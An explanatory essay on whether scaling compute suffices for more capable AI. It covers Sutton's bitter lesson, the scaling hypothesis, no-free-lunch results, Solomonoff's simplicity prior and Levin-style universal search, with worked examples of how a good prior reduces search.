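# Is scaling compute enough for much more capable AI, and what does a good prior add?

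## What does the bitter lesson claim, and what would it mean for compute alone to be enough?

In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which can use ever more computation have beaten methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge of the problem.

Many people have since taken a stronger message from the essay, that more computation is the only thing AI still needs. Whether they are right depends a good deal on a system's prior, which Sutton hardly discusses. "Prior" is the statistical term for what a system favours before it has seen the problem.

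### The basic terms, with one example

Suppose a file is locked with a four-digit code and a program has to open it. The program tries the 10,000 possible codes one at a time until the file opens. Generating and testing candidate answers like this is called search. The lock is the checker, which is anything that shows whether a candidate is right. In other problems, the checker can be the rules of chess, a suite of software tests or a proof-verifying program. Each try takes a fixed amount of calculation, and the total is the compute. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and they call a tenfold increase an order of magnitude.

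A program that tries the codes in random order has even odds of success after 5,000 tries. But people don't pick codes at random. Suppose half of them use a birthday, with the day before the month. Only 366 codes have that form, so a program that starts with the birthdays opens half of all files within 366 tries. The lock and the computer are the same, and only the prior has changed, which is the weighting the program gives to possible answers before it has any evidence about this particular file.

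The program can get that prior in two ways. A programmer who knows that people often use birthdays can write that rule in by hand, as built-in structure. Or the program can form a learned prior by counting how often each code appears among a few hundred thousand that other people chose, then guessing the most common ones first. Learning takes compute and data in advance but reduces the search afterwards. The learned prior may also include habits the programmer never thought of, such as choosing 2580, which runs straight down the middle of a phone keypad.

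### Sutton's argument

Moore's law is the observation that chip makers fit about twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. Sutton starts from a more general version, that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. He complains that most AI researchers have worked as if their computers would never get faster, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available.

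He then describes a pattern. Researchers build what they know into their systems, which always helps in the short term, and they enjoy doing it. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. Eventually, other people make a breakthrough by scaling up search and learning instead. The lesson is bitter because this approach beats the one researchers preferred.

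Sutton has four cases:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about twenty years later, once programmers combined search with learning from games that the program played against itself.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning has since gone further the same way.
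- In computer vision, researchers gave up hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes in favour of neural networks (large webs of adjustable numbers, which training tunes to reduce errors on examples).

Sutton allows that adding knowledge and adding compute "need not run counter to each other", but he argues that in practice they tend to. Time that a researcher spends on one is time not spent on the other, people become committed to the approach they have invested in, and hand-written knowledge tends to complicate a method until it can no longer make good use of a bigger computer. He supports the first two reasons with history, not measurements. Both concern the habits of researchers, so a team with better habits might well combine knowledge and compute.

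Sutton's other concession is in his discussion of computer vision. Modern vision networks, he writes, "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means that the network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so that a cat in the corner sets off the same response as a cat in the middle. Researchers built this in by hand, and it encodes a symmetry, since moving the cat doesn't change what it is. Yet Sutton later lists symmetries, along with space, objects and multiple agents, among the things researchers should stop building in. The essay is easiest to read as arguing for less hand-built structure over time, and of a more general kind, rather than for none.

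The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). His first example was convolution, which builds in the assumption that objects can appear anywhere in the frame. He argued that a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more compute. People also put in knowledge, he said, when they assemble and label millions of training images or design a network for each new task. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI now succeeds without human ingenuity. He has a point, since the ingenuity did move elsewhere, but it also changed in kind. A filter that suits any photograph takes much less knowledge of the world than a written description of a stop sign, and the methods that lost in Sutton's four cases mostly relied on that kind of description.

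A more awkward problem is that the essay gives no timescale. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, pointed out in his notes on the essay that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, fits Sutton's story well. But Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that the same approach in 1997 would have lost badly to that year's champion program, which combined search with a great deal of hand-written chess knowledge. As a counterexample to Sutton, he notes that better algorithms that came from human understanding have brought far more progress in factoring large integers than Moore's law has. Nielsen thinks that dismissing this example because factoring isn't AI would avoid the difficulty by reserving the word "AI" for problems on which human understanding has done poorly.

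Compute may not keep getting cheaper. Brooks cited computer architects who saw the doubling time for a single chip stretching from one year towards twenty. Nielsen agreed about the slowdown but guessed that specialised chips and stacking circuits in three dimensions might still increase compute per unit of cost by another factor of a million over the next few decades. Buyers can also spend more, which gives a training run more compute even if the price doesn't fall.

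Sutton now states the thesis modestly. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel offered him a mild reading of it, that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than compute, so one should want techniques that exploit compute. Sutton said "Yep". Later in the interview, he said that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next seventy years.

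### Three claims that people run together

The claim that compute is enough goes well beyond an observation about the past. At least three claims go by the same name, and some are much stronger than others.

- The bitter lesson proper: in the long run, general methods that can absorb more compute beat hand-built knowledge.
- The scaling hypothesis: methods that already exist will reach general intelligence if they get enough compute and data.
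- Brute force: enough compute solves any problem, whatever the method.

The bitter lesson is a claim about which of two ways of doing research works better, not about how far the better one can go. Someone can accept it and still think that today's methods will stall. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) treats the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" as a popular belief that grew out of Sutton's essay, possibly through misreading, and argues that scale is necessary but insufficient. One can also accept the lesson and doubt that generality is the right aim. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes this position, using protein folding as an example. It argues that as compute grows, the builders of such a system need to know less about proteins, but they still gain by focusing the system on proteins alone.

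The scaling hypothesis is a prediction, and its best-known statement is the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. He wrote it in response to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text on a large sample of the internet. The model had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was 117 times as large. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Branwen used this and similar results to propose what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasted this with a weak version, which he ascribed to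 DeepMind, in which compute matters a great deal, but mostly as a tool for finding the right algorithms, which researchers still have to invent piece by piece.

Branwen argues that learning to predict text can lead to intelligence. He measures prediction by the average number of bits a model needs to encode the next character, where fewer bits mean better prediction. A model that guesses at random needs 8. Learning how common each letter is brings the figure to about 5, learning words brings it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the model's sentences start to make sense. Humans need roughly 0.7. Later gains are small even when they reflect important abilities. For example, a model that always gets "he" and "she" right beats one that flips a coin by less than 0.02 bits per character. So to close the last fraction of a bit, a model must learn whatever it still lacks, such as keeping track of who in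 a story is dead, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt. Branwen asks on what grounds anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicts text as well as a person does.

This is hard to fault as an argument about the end point, but it gives no estimate of the resources needed to get there, and Branwen admitted that it had never convinced him by itself. Training might need more text than exists. The models might have to grow by a hundred orders of magnitude, or might level off because abstraction requires a different architecture. He was persuaded by evidence that the scaling curves continued. His follow-up two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), reports that the hypothesis "holds up", though he was assessing his own forecast.

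In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) also distinguish a weak version from a strong one, but they define them differently. Their weak hypothesis is only that a model's error on unseen data falls as a power law in compute, meaning that error is proportional to compute raised to a fixed negative exponent. They cite exponents from −0.07 to −0.35 across different tasks. Halving the error takes about seven times the compute at −0.35 and about 20,000 times at −0.07. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They consider the weak version testable but uninteresting, and the strong version untestable as it stands because its supporters don't say beforehand which abilities will appear or when. Branwen's prediction is stronger still, because it requires the new abilities to add up to general intelligence.

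*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes how people have come to regard "bigger model, more compute, better result" as nearly trivial, while those who train models know many of the details only from practice, with little theory behind them. Confidence in the trend therefore rests mainly on its record so far, but that is no reason to expect the trend to break.

Even the hypothesis's supporters don't believe that compute is literally all that's needed. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Patel that he still holds the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, and that it is basically the same as Sutton's. On this view, clever new techniques matter little and about seven things matter a lot. Two are raw compute and length of training, which is largely more compute. The rest, which people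 have to supply, are the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items to do with keeping the arithmetic stable.

One more precise version of "compute alone is enough" is that existing methods could reach a given ability, at a price somebody could pay, if we changed only the amount of compute and the data that goes with it. If this is true of general intelligence, the only work left is to scale up compute and gather data, as *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* notes of the slogan.

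The brute-force claim drops the condition about price, which makes it close to mathematically trivial. Theorists have defined procedures that solve AI in theory. The best known is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable account of its surroundings and gives more weight to the shorter ones. But Branwen notes that such procedures call for computers "bigger than the universe". The same problem arises with the locked file if its four digits are replaced with twenty random letters and digits, which gives about 10³¹ possibilities. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take over 400 billion years, about thirty times the age of the universe.

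Brute force also needs a way to recognise good results. A program can print every possible novel of a given length, but this is useless unless something can pick out the good ones. A milder form of this worry applies to the scaling hypothesis. Amodei says his one remaining fundamental doubt is about work that is hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, although he adds that skills learned on verifiable tasks already carry over substantially to such work.

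The first claim can hold while the other two fail. Suppose that by 2045 the best systems in every field are general learners with almost nothing written in by hand. Suppose also that today's kind of network levelled off well short of general intelligence, that these learners use a training method nobody had thought of in 2026, and that long passwords are still safe from brute force. Then Sutton was right about the general trend, but the scaling hypothesis and the belief in brute force were wrong. Sutton's own expectations are close to this. He told Patel that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede language models.

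### How good does the prior have to be?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who posts online as Capybaralet, asks how good a prior a learner needs in order to succeed, a question that underlies all three claims. He starts from the "no free lunch" results in learning theory. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* presents them using an unknown function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs, where every possible function is equally likely. A learner then can't infer anything about unseen examples from the ones it has seen, and no method does better than any other on average. A learner that succeeds must therefore have a prior that suits the world it is in.

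He mentions two possible answers. One is that the prior might need almost nothing in it. For example, it could weight each hypothesis by 2^-L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it in any common programming language, such as Python. This prior favors simple explanations but contains no facts about physics, people or language. Some people have speculated that it already fits our universe well enough for something like AIXI to become superintelligent within our lifetimes. If they are right, compute is most of what's missing. The other answer is that this prior might be far too weak, and nothing will make progress without a much better one, which would have to come from somewhere.

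A prior can come from programmers, but Sutton's history suggests they are a poor source. It can also come from evolution. Amodei points out that a human brain starts with its regions already connected to its inputs and outputs, whereas a language model starts as random numbers, and he suggests thinking of the model's training as something between human evolution and human learning. The source that matters most for the scaling hypothesis is training data. Branwen holds that networks trained on a great many tasks learn informative priors, which let them learn new tasks from far fewer examples. If so, compute can produce the prior as well as run the search, and Krueger's question becomes how much compute and data it takes to get from a poor prior to a good enough one.

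The word "prior" has two uses in this debate. So far it has meant the system's prior, the weighting that a learner or a searching program gives to possible answers. A forecaster's prior is what someone predicting AI progress should believe about the effect of more compute before weighing the specific evidence. Amodei recalls that when he first saw scaling work, in 2019, he gave it about a 50% chance of going all the way; by February 2026 he gave 90% to AI on the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. These are beliefs about AI systems, and they can be badly wrong even if the systems have excellent priors. Krueger suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from different guesses about how good a system's prior has to be, and so far there has been very little theory to constrain those guesses.

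## Why does learning need a prior at all?

Krueger's question starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which we can work through by hand with a small example. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara vote on motions, and a learner has to predict which combinations of votes make a motion pass. The learner has records of six of the eight possible combinations. The motion failed when at most one person voted yes. It passed when only Ann and Cara voted yes, and when only Ben and Cara did. The two missing combinations are the one where only Ann and Ben vote yes and the one where all three do.

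Either missing case could go either way, so four rules fit the records:

| Rule | Ann and Ben yes, Cara no | All three yes |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must vote yes | passes | passes |
| Cara and at least one other must vote yes | fails | passes |
| Exactly two people must vote yes | passes | fails |
| Cara and exactly one other must vote yes | fails | fails |

A learner that assumes the rule is majority voting predicts "passes" for both unseen cases. It gets two cases right under the top rule, one under each of the middle rules and none under the bottom rule, for a total of four out of eight. Any other pair of predictions also scores four out of eight, because each column has two passes and two fails. If all four rules are equally likely, every learner's expected score on the unseen cases is 50%, however much compute it uses.

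*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version by the same kind of counting. If a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions still fit. At each unseen input, these functions split evenly among the k outputs. For the committee, 2^(8−6) = 4 functions still fit. With twenty voters there would be 1,048,576 combinations of votes, and a learner that had seen the results for a million of them would still be guessing on the other 48,576.

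More compute doesn't help because there is nothing left to calculate. The learner can list the four rules instantly, but the records fit all four equally well, and it lacks the fact about the committee that would distinguish them. By contrast, a program with no idea of the code could still open the locked file, because it got new information from every try. The committee's learner has no such checker and must predict before it sees the result.

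A little prior knowledge helps. If the learner starts with the fact that a unanimous vote always passes, it can drop the bottom two rules. It then gets the unanimous case right every time and the other case half the time, so its expected score rises to 75% with no extra computation. More generally, the 2020 paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* shows that how well a learner generalises depends on how closely it is aligned with the real distribution of problems.

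A learner can get a prior from experience only if it has another prior to start from. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem applies here too. If every possible series of problems is equally likely, solving the first hundred reveals nothing about the next. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature is born with a fixed response to every input and dies if it responds wrongly. If the starting population contains all possible sets of responses in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. A language model can learn a great deal from its training text only because its design and training method already favour some ways of generalising from that text.

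### A prior that favours short programs

The standard reply to the theorem is that real-world problems aren't uniformly distributed. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out how strange the uniform assumption is. Under it, someone who has seen a million 1s in a row should still give even odds that the next digit is a 0.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs it. This is one way to say what is special about the million 1s, which a single line of code can print. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so at most about one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Because almost all strings are this close to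 incompressible, averaging over all possible problems means averaging almost entirely over noise.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on this idea. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of L bits is 2^−L, so every extra bit halves it. The Solomonoff prior gives each sequence of observations the probability that a random program would print it. To predict the next observation, an ideal learner keeps every program whose output matches the data so far and averages their predictions, weighting each program by its probability, 2^−L. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argued in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a universal bias of this sort could let one algorithm succeed in every interesting domain.

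The case for the prior rests mainly on a bound on its total error. Prediction error here is measured in bits. A predictor loses one bit if it gave probability 1/2 to what happened, two bits if it gave 1/4, and nothing if it was certain and right. Let the true source be whatever process generates the data, possibly with some randomness, and suppose that a program of L bits describes it. The Solomonoff predictor is a weighted mixture that includes this program with a weight of about 2^−L, so for any data x:

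probability under the mixture ≥ 2^−L × probability under the true source

Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about error:

total error of the mixture ≤ total error of the true source + L

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the general form of the bound, in which the extra error is at most −log of the weight the prior gave to the right predictor. When the description of the source is the shortest possible, L is the source's Kolmogorov complexity. L doesn't grow with the amount of data. If the true source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the predictor loses at most about 1,000 bits more than one that knew the source from the start, whether it makes ten thousand predictions or a trillion. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* notes that this holds even if an adversary picks the source, so long as a computer could generate the data.

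The length of a program depends on the language, but changing languages adds at most the length of an interpreter to L. Putting the interpreter before a program written in one language lets it run in another, and the interpreter has the same length for every program.

That constant can still matter when data are scarce. A 100-kilobyte interpreter is 800,000 bits long. Assigning a 50% probability to each of a million yes/no outcomes gives a total error of a million bits, so a guarantee that allows 800,000 bits of extra error is very weak. Over a trillion outcomes, the same 800,000 bits are negligible.

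In the committee example, the choice of language can badly mislead a learner that has only a few records. Write a, b and c for the votes of Ann, Ben and Cara, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In Python, majority voting is `a+b+c>1`, which takes seven characters. The oddest rule in the table, that Cara and exactly one other must vote yes, is `a+b&c`, which takes only five. (Python adds Ann's and Ben's votes, then returns the last binary digit of the total if Cara voted yes, or 0 if she voted no.) At eight bits per character, a prior based on the length of these expressions makes the odd rule 2^16, or about 65,000, times as likely as majority voting. A language with a built-in majority command could make majority voting more likely instead. One record of a unanimous yes vote that passed would rule out the odd rule in any language, but the learner has to predict without that record.

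Sterkenburg writes that for a given sequence, the difference in complexity between two languages "can be literally anything". Ebtekar and colleagues try to solve this problem by giving programs access to all the information a learner already has. A program with access to a library can look up *Hamlet* instead of containing the text, and it can look up an interpreter in the same way. They prove that another predictor can outperform this version only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains extra information about the data. This makes the choice of language much less important, but the prior is no longer generic, because it now includes everything in the library.

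### Do real data and real networks favour simplicity?

Solomonoff's prior helps only if the problems people care about have fairly simple sources. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by compressing datasets. An ordinary compression program shrank a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled the data at random. If the data were uniform noise, the chance of compressing them to 393 megabytes would be less than one in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. This rules out the theorem's assumption that the data are uniform noise, though few people would have expected that of product reviews.

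Their work on labels is more relevant to learning. A dataset's labels are the answers a learner has to predict, such as which animal a photograph shows. The researchers trained small networks to predict the labels, then added up the space needed to store a compressed network and a correction for its errors. For image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tried, this took much less space than storing the labels directly, which means the relationship between inputs and labels was itself compressible.

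They also trained a vision network on tables of data about subjects such as advert clicks and airline delays, by turning each column into a pixel. Convolution is the wrong built-in structure for this, since adjacent columns needn't be related. The network still did well. A bound calculated from its training error and compressed size came close to its actual error on new data, so a preference for simple solutions accounted for most of its success.

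This shows that the prior transfers, but not that it is the best one for tables. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites work arguing that networks built from ReLUs, a standard component, have a bias that is nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for tabular data. Both findings can be true, because a generic preference for simplicity can do much better than chance and still do worse than a prior suited to the problem.

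Language models showed a similar preference. The team generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2+i)×i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula got longer, much as it would under Solomonoff's prior, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, so the team also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. These also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complicated ones, and trained GPT-2 models had an even stronger preference. Some of the bias therefore comes from the architecture and the way engineers set the initial weights, and training adds to it.

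Goldblum and colleagues also considered how much people contribute when they choose an architecture. Suppose a practitioner picks the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples. With 99% probability, the chosen model's error on those examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on new data. Choosing one model out of 100 million takes about 27 bits. An automatic procedure could therefore choose using fairly little data, although it would have to train 100 million models first.

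Researchers have since tried to find where the preference comes from. In a 2025 experiment that Sterkenburg discusses, Mingard and colleagues repeatedly gave a network random weights and recorded which yes/no function it computed, the same type of function as the committee's rule. The probability of each function was roughly 2 to the minus its complexity, measured by a standard compression method. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small acts as a very strong prior for short programs. Jacot proved a related link between the size of the weights and the size of the smallest circuit that does the same job, but Ebtekar and colleagues caution that it isn't clear whether practical training methods minimise the quantity in his proof.

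None of this yet explains why simple networks should predict well. Classical learning theory proves that a learner restricted to a small class of models will do about as well on new data as on its training data. The newer accounts instead describe a preference for simple individual models among the many that fit the data perfectly, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that they come with no such proof. Sterkenburg is also sceptical of treating the networks' bias as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior. Any predictor that a computer can run counts as an approximation under some choice of language and cut-off, so he thinks it more useful to ask which kinds of data a network's bias suits. Ebtekar and colleagues add that past success on real datasets can't justify the bias by itself, because that inference assumes future problems will resemble past ones. They are right about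 the logic, but forecasters have to make that assumption about nearly everything.

### Is a generic prior good enough?

One of the two answers Krueger considered is that a simplicity prior is enough, and the case for it rests on the error bound. Suppose the source of all the text on the internet would take a billion bits to describe. This figure is made up, but it leaves room for a lot of facts about physics, people and language. Over a training text of ten trillion characters, a predictor that started with none of those facts would lose at most an extra 0.0001 bits per character on average. That is far less than the roughly 0.02 bits Branwen attributed to always getting "he" and "she" right. With this much data, starting from a generic prior reduces accuracy very little.

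Evidence from real networks gives this some support, since a single preference for simplicity helped with images, tables and number sequences. The recent history of computer vision also gives it some support. Ebtekar and colleagues note that methods with even weaker built-in structure have largely replaced convolutional networks since Sutton's essay.

The case that scaling compute isn't enough begins with the fact that no computer can run the ideal predictor. The predictor would have to run every program to find the ones that match the data, but some programs run forever without producing the next digit, and no general procedure can identify all of them. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam goes further. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. A computer can generate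 this sequence too, so a universal predictor should learn it, but this predictor never will. Every real learner therefore misses some patterns that a computer could produce. This may matter little in practice, since few natural processes are set up to make a particular predictor fail.

A more serious objection is that a weak prior needs fewer assumptions but more compute. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is only about twelve characters of code, so trying them all is nearly as hopeless as guessing a password of twenty random letters and digits. Even universal search, a method that divides running time among all programs, takes time that grows as 2^L, where L is the length in bits of the program it has to find. Short programs can also be very slow. The laws of physics might fit in a short program, but to predict what one person will see next, the program would have to simulate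 the universe up to the present and then find that person in it. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so it can put most of its weight on explanations that nobody could ever use.

Neural networks avoid most of this computation by adjusting their weights a little at a time instead of testing programs one by one. But this makes them less general. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, does a limited amount of computation on each input, so it cannot run many simple algorithms. A model can do more computation if it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ebtekar and colleagues see this as a step towards general computation, and they think there is evidence that the leading AI systems already roughly approximate Solomonoff's ideal.

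The optimistic answer is therefore convincing about data but much weaker about compute. A generic prior is good enough in principle when observations are plentiful, though when data is scarce, even *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* leans towards trusting the priors that evolution gave us. But the error bound assumes unlimited computation, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyse the trade-off between time and data. They suggest that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. His computation was limited, so he would have needed a far better prior.

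## How much searching does a good prior save?

We can put a number on how much computation a better prior saves. Suppose a program draws guesses at random according to its prior, and a checker that never makes a mistake tests each one. If the prior gives the right answer a probability of p, the program needs 1/p guesses on average. To see why, call the average N. The program always makes one guess. With probability 1 − p that guess fails and the program is back where it started, with another N guesses to go on average:

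N = 1 + (1 − p) × N

If a prior gives the correct candidate probability p, a program that tries candidates from most to least likely will find it in at most N = 1/p tries, because no more than 1/p candidates can each have a probability of p or more.

Doubling p, the probability that the prior gives to the right answer, therefore halves the search. Each doubling is one bit of prior information.

Suppose the answer is a string of 60 binary digits. There are 2^60 such strings, so a blind search takes about 10^18 tries. A prior worth 40 bits makes the right answer 2^40 times as likely and leaves 2^20 tries, or about a million. At a million tries a second, the search takes about one second instead of more than 30,000 years.

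More compute can also make up for missing bits. Doubling the compute doubles the number of tries, which adds one bit. If the available compute grew fivefold every year, it would add log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, a year, and making up for the 40 missing bits would take about 17 years. But 40 bits is only five characters of text at eight bits each, so a very short hint can replace a great deal of hardware.

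In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber calculated that a computer with the mass of the Sun, running at the physical limit of speed, might take a minute to find a program with 200 bits that its prior didn't supply, if the program took 10^20 steps to run. He expected 300 such bits, which is less than 40 characters, to stay out of reach for centuries.

### Tasks with many steps

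A proof or a piece of software takes many steps, and the probabilities of getting them right multiply. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a system has the same independent chance of getting each one right, and one wrong step ruins the whole attempt. The table compares a checker that tests only the finished attempt with one that tests every step as the system takes it.

| Chance of getting each step right | Full attempts needed if the checker sees only the end | Single steps needed if the checker tests each one |
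|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10^30 | 200 |
| 0.9 | about 38,000 | 111 |
| 0.99 | about 3 | 101 |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the number of full attempts by a factor of nearly 14,000. This reduction is equivalent to almost 14 bits, or about six years of fivefold annual growth in compute. Small improvements in a system's judgement at each step can therefore greatly reduce the searching that long tasks require.

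Checking every step makes an even larger difference, because the system can repeat a step until it is right and then move on. In the middle row, each step takes 1/0.9, or about 1.1, tries on average. These tries add up across steps instead of multiplying, so doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 only raises the total from 111 single steps to 222. Without step-by-step checks, the number of full attempts rises from 38,000 to 1.4 billion. A worn combination lock is easy to open for the same reason. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, a four-digit code takes at most 40 tries instead of 10,000.

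Occasional checks give much of the benefit of checking every step. If each step has a 0.9 chance of being right and a check follows every ten steps, each block of ten takes about 2.9 attempts on average, so a 100-step task takes about 290 steps in total.

The calculation needs a checker that recognises useful steps, which is hard to find because for many problems recognising them takes nearly as much skill as solving the problem. A proof checker can confirm that each step is valid, but someone can write pages of valid algebra without getting closer to the theorem. Real errors also differ from those in the table. A system that notices a mistake can go back and fix it, but one that misunderstands the task may make the same mistake in every attempt.

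### Searching for a program instead of an answer

So far we have assumed that every try takes the same time, but some candidates take much longer to test than others. Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), which contains work he first presented in 1984, compares this problem to choosing bets in a gambling house. All the bets have the same prize, but each has its own chance of winning, p, and its own price, d. A gambler who wants to spend as little as possible before winning should always take the remaining bet with the highest p/d. If we replace the price with the time t needed to produce and test a candidate, the best order is from highest p/t to lowest.

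A searcher usually doesn't know t in advance. Solomonoff's procedure sets a limit T and tests every candidate for which t/p is below T, stopping each test once its t/p reaches T. If no candidate works, it doubles T and starts again. The total time is a small multiple of t/p for the right answer. Solomonoff calculates that this is within a factor of two of the fastest possible search, provided the prior already contains everything the searcher knows about the problem. He warns that this doesn't solve most of AI, because getting all that knowledge into the prior is the hard part.

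In 1973 Leonid Levin published the best-known method of this kind, universal search, which looks for a program that can produce the answer. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains that a program of L bits gets a share 2^−L of the total running time, and the search checks whatever each program outputs. If some program of L bits solves the problem, it will have had enough time to finish once the whole search has used 2^L times as much:

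search time ≤ 2^L × (time the solver needs + time to check its answer)

This holds for every solver, including the best one, even if nobody knows beforehand which one is best. The shares of time act as a prior that favours short programs, much like the prior used in Solomonoff induction.

The factor 2^L depends on the solver and not on the size of the problem, but it can make universal search impractical. Suppose the best solver needs 1,000 steps and the computer does a billion steps a second. If the solver is 30 bits long, the search takes up to 18 minutes. If it is 100 bits long, the search could take up to about 40 million billion years. Computer scientists who study how running times grow usually ignore constant factors, and by that standard universal search is as fast as the best solver for any problem with a quick checker. Hutter designed a search that reduces the multiplying factor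 to five, but it has to look for a proof that the solver works, and its start-up time grows exponentially with the length of that proof.

Levin doubts that the constant has to be huge. *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) points out that each wasted bit in the way a searcher writes its programs doubles the search time, so a practical universal search would need a language that wastes almost no bits. Levin suspects that human brains have something like this, since they evolved for jumping in trees yet proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He admits that this is only a feeling, and the mathematical question of how small the constant can be is still open.

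Levin's example is weaker than it looks, because the people who proved the theorem began with centuries of other people's mathematics, which is a large learned prior. Levin replies that computers can search the same papers, so the papers alone can't explain what people do. Even so, the example doesn't show how much the proof depended on the brain's starting prior and how much on education.

### What earlier solutions are worth

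A searcher can shrink the factor 2^L by learning from problems it has already solved. Solomonoff proposed using each solution to update the prior, so that operations that are often useful get shorter codes. One of his examples is a machine that learns arithmetic from lines such as "35, 41, + : 76". The machine writes programs in a language of seven symbols, so the three-symbol program "first number, second number, add" initially has a probability of 1/343. After several such lines, the machine can detect that the programs always start with the same two symbols and that the sign determines the third, which brings the probability of the right program close to 1.

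Schmidhuber tested the idea on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Thirty disks take at least 2^30 − 1 moves, over a billion, so a blind search through sequences of moves is hopeless. But a short program that calls itself can produce the moves for any number of disks. Schmidhuber's system, OOPS, used a version of Levin's method to search for such a program.

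OOPS couldn't solve the Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks within a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then gave it an easier task first, writing any given number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It found a general solution in about seven hours, which, like the solution to the Hanoi puzzle, was a program that calls itself. Within another three days or so it had a program that solved the puzzle for every size up to 30 disks. This new program began by raising the probability of the instructions that the earlier solution used. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, a gain of ten bits, and that the search would have taken several years without it.

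He also worked out what a programmer could have done with hindsight. OOPS had 73 basic instructions, but the core of its Hanoi program uses only seven. If all instructions are equally likely, a particular sequence of seven has about a one in 11 trillion chance of being picked. If the programmer deletes the other 66 instructions, the chance rises to about one in 800,000. Deleting them would have provided about 24 bits, compared with the ten that OOPS learned, but the programmer would have needed to know the solution already, and the language would no longer have been able to express every program.

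More recently, Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, turned this into a general theory of learning for AI agents that have a perfect checker. Such an agent could in principle find any answer by trying everything, so the only thing it gains from learning is speed. Let h be a successful solution, including the steps that lead to it, and let D be the data from earlier tasks. Their main result is:

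log₂(speed-up) = bits needed to describe h − bits needed to describe h given D

The number of bits is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to h, so the right-hand side is the information the data share with the solution. The formula is the 1/p rule in logarithms, and Achille and Soatto say the proof takes one line of algebra. If the model compresses as well as any program could, the bit counts become Kolmogorov complexities, and the formula gives the best speed-up any learner could get from the data.

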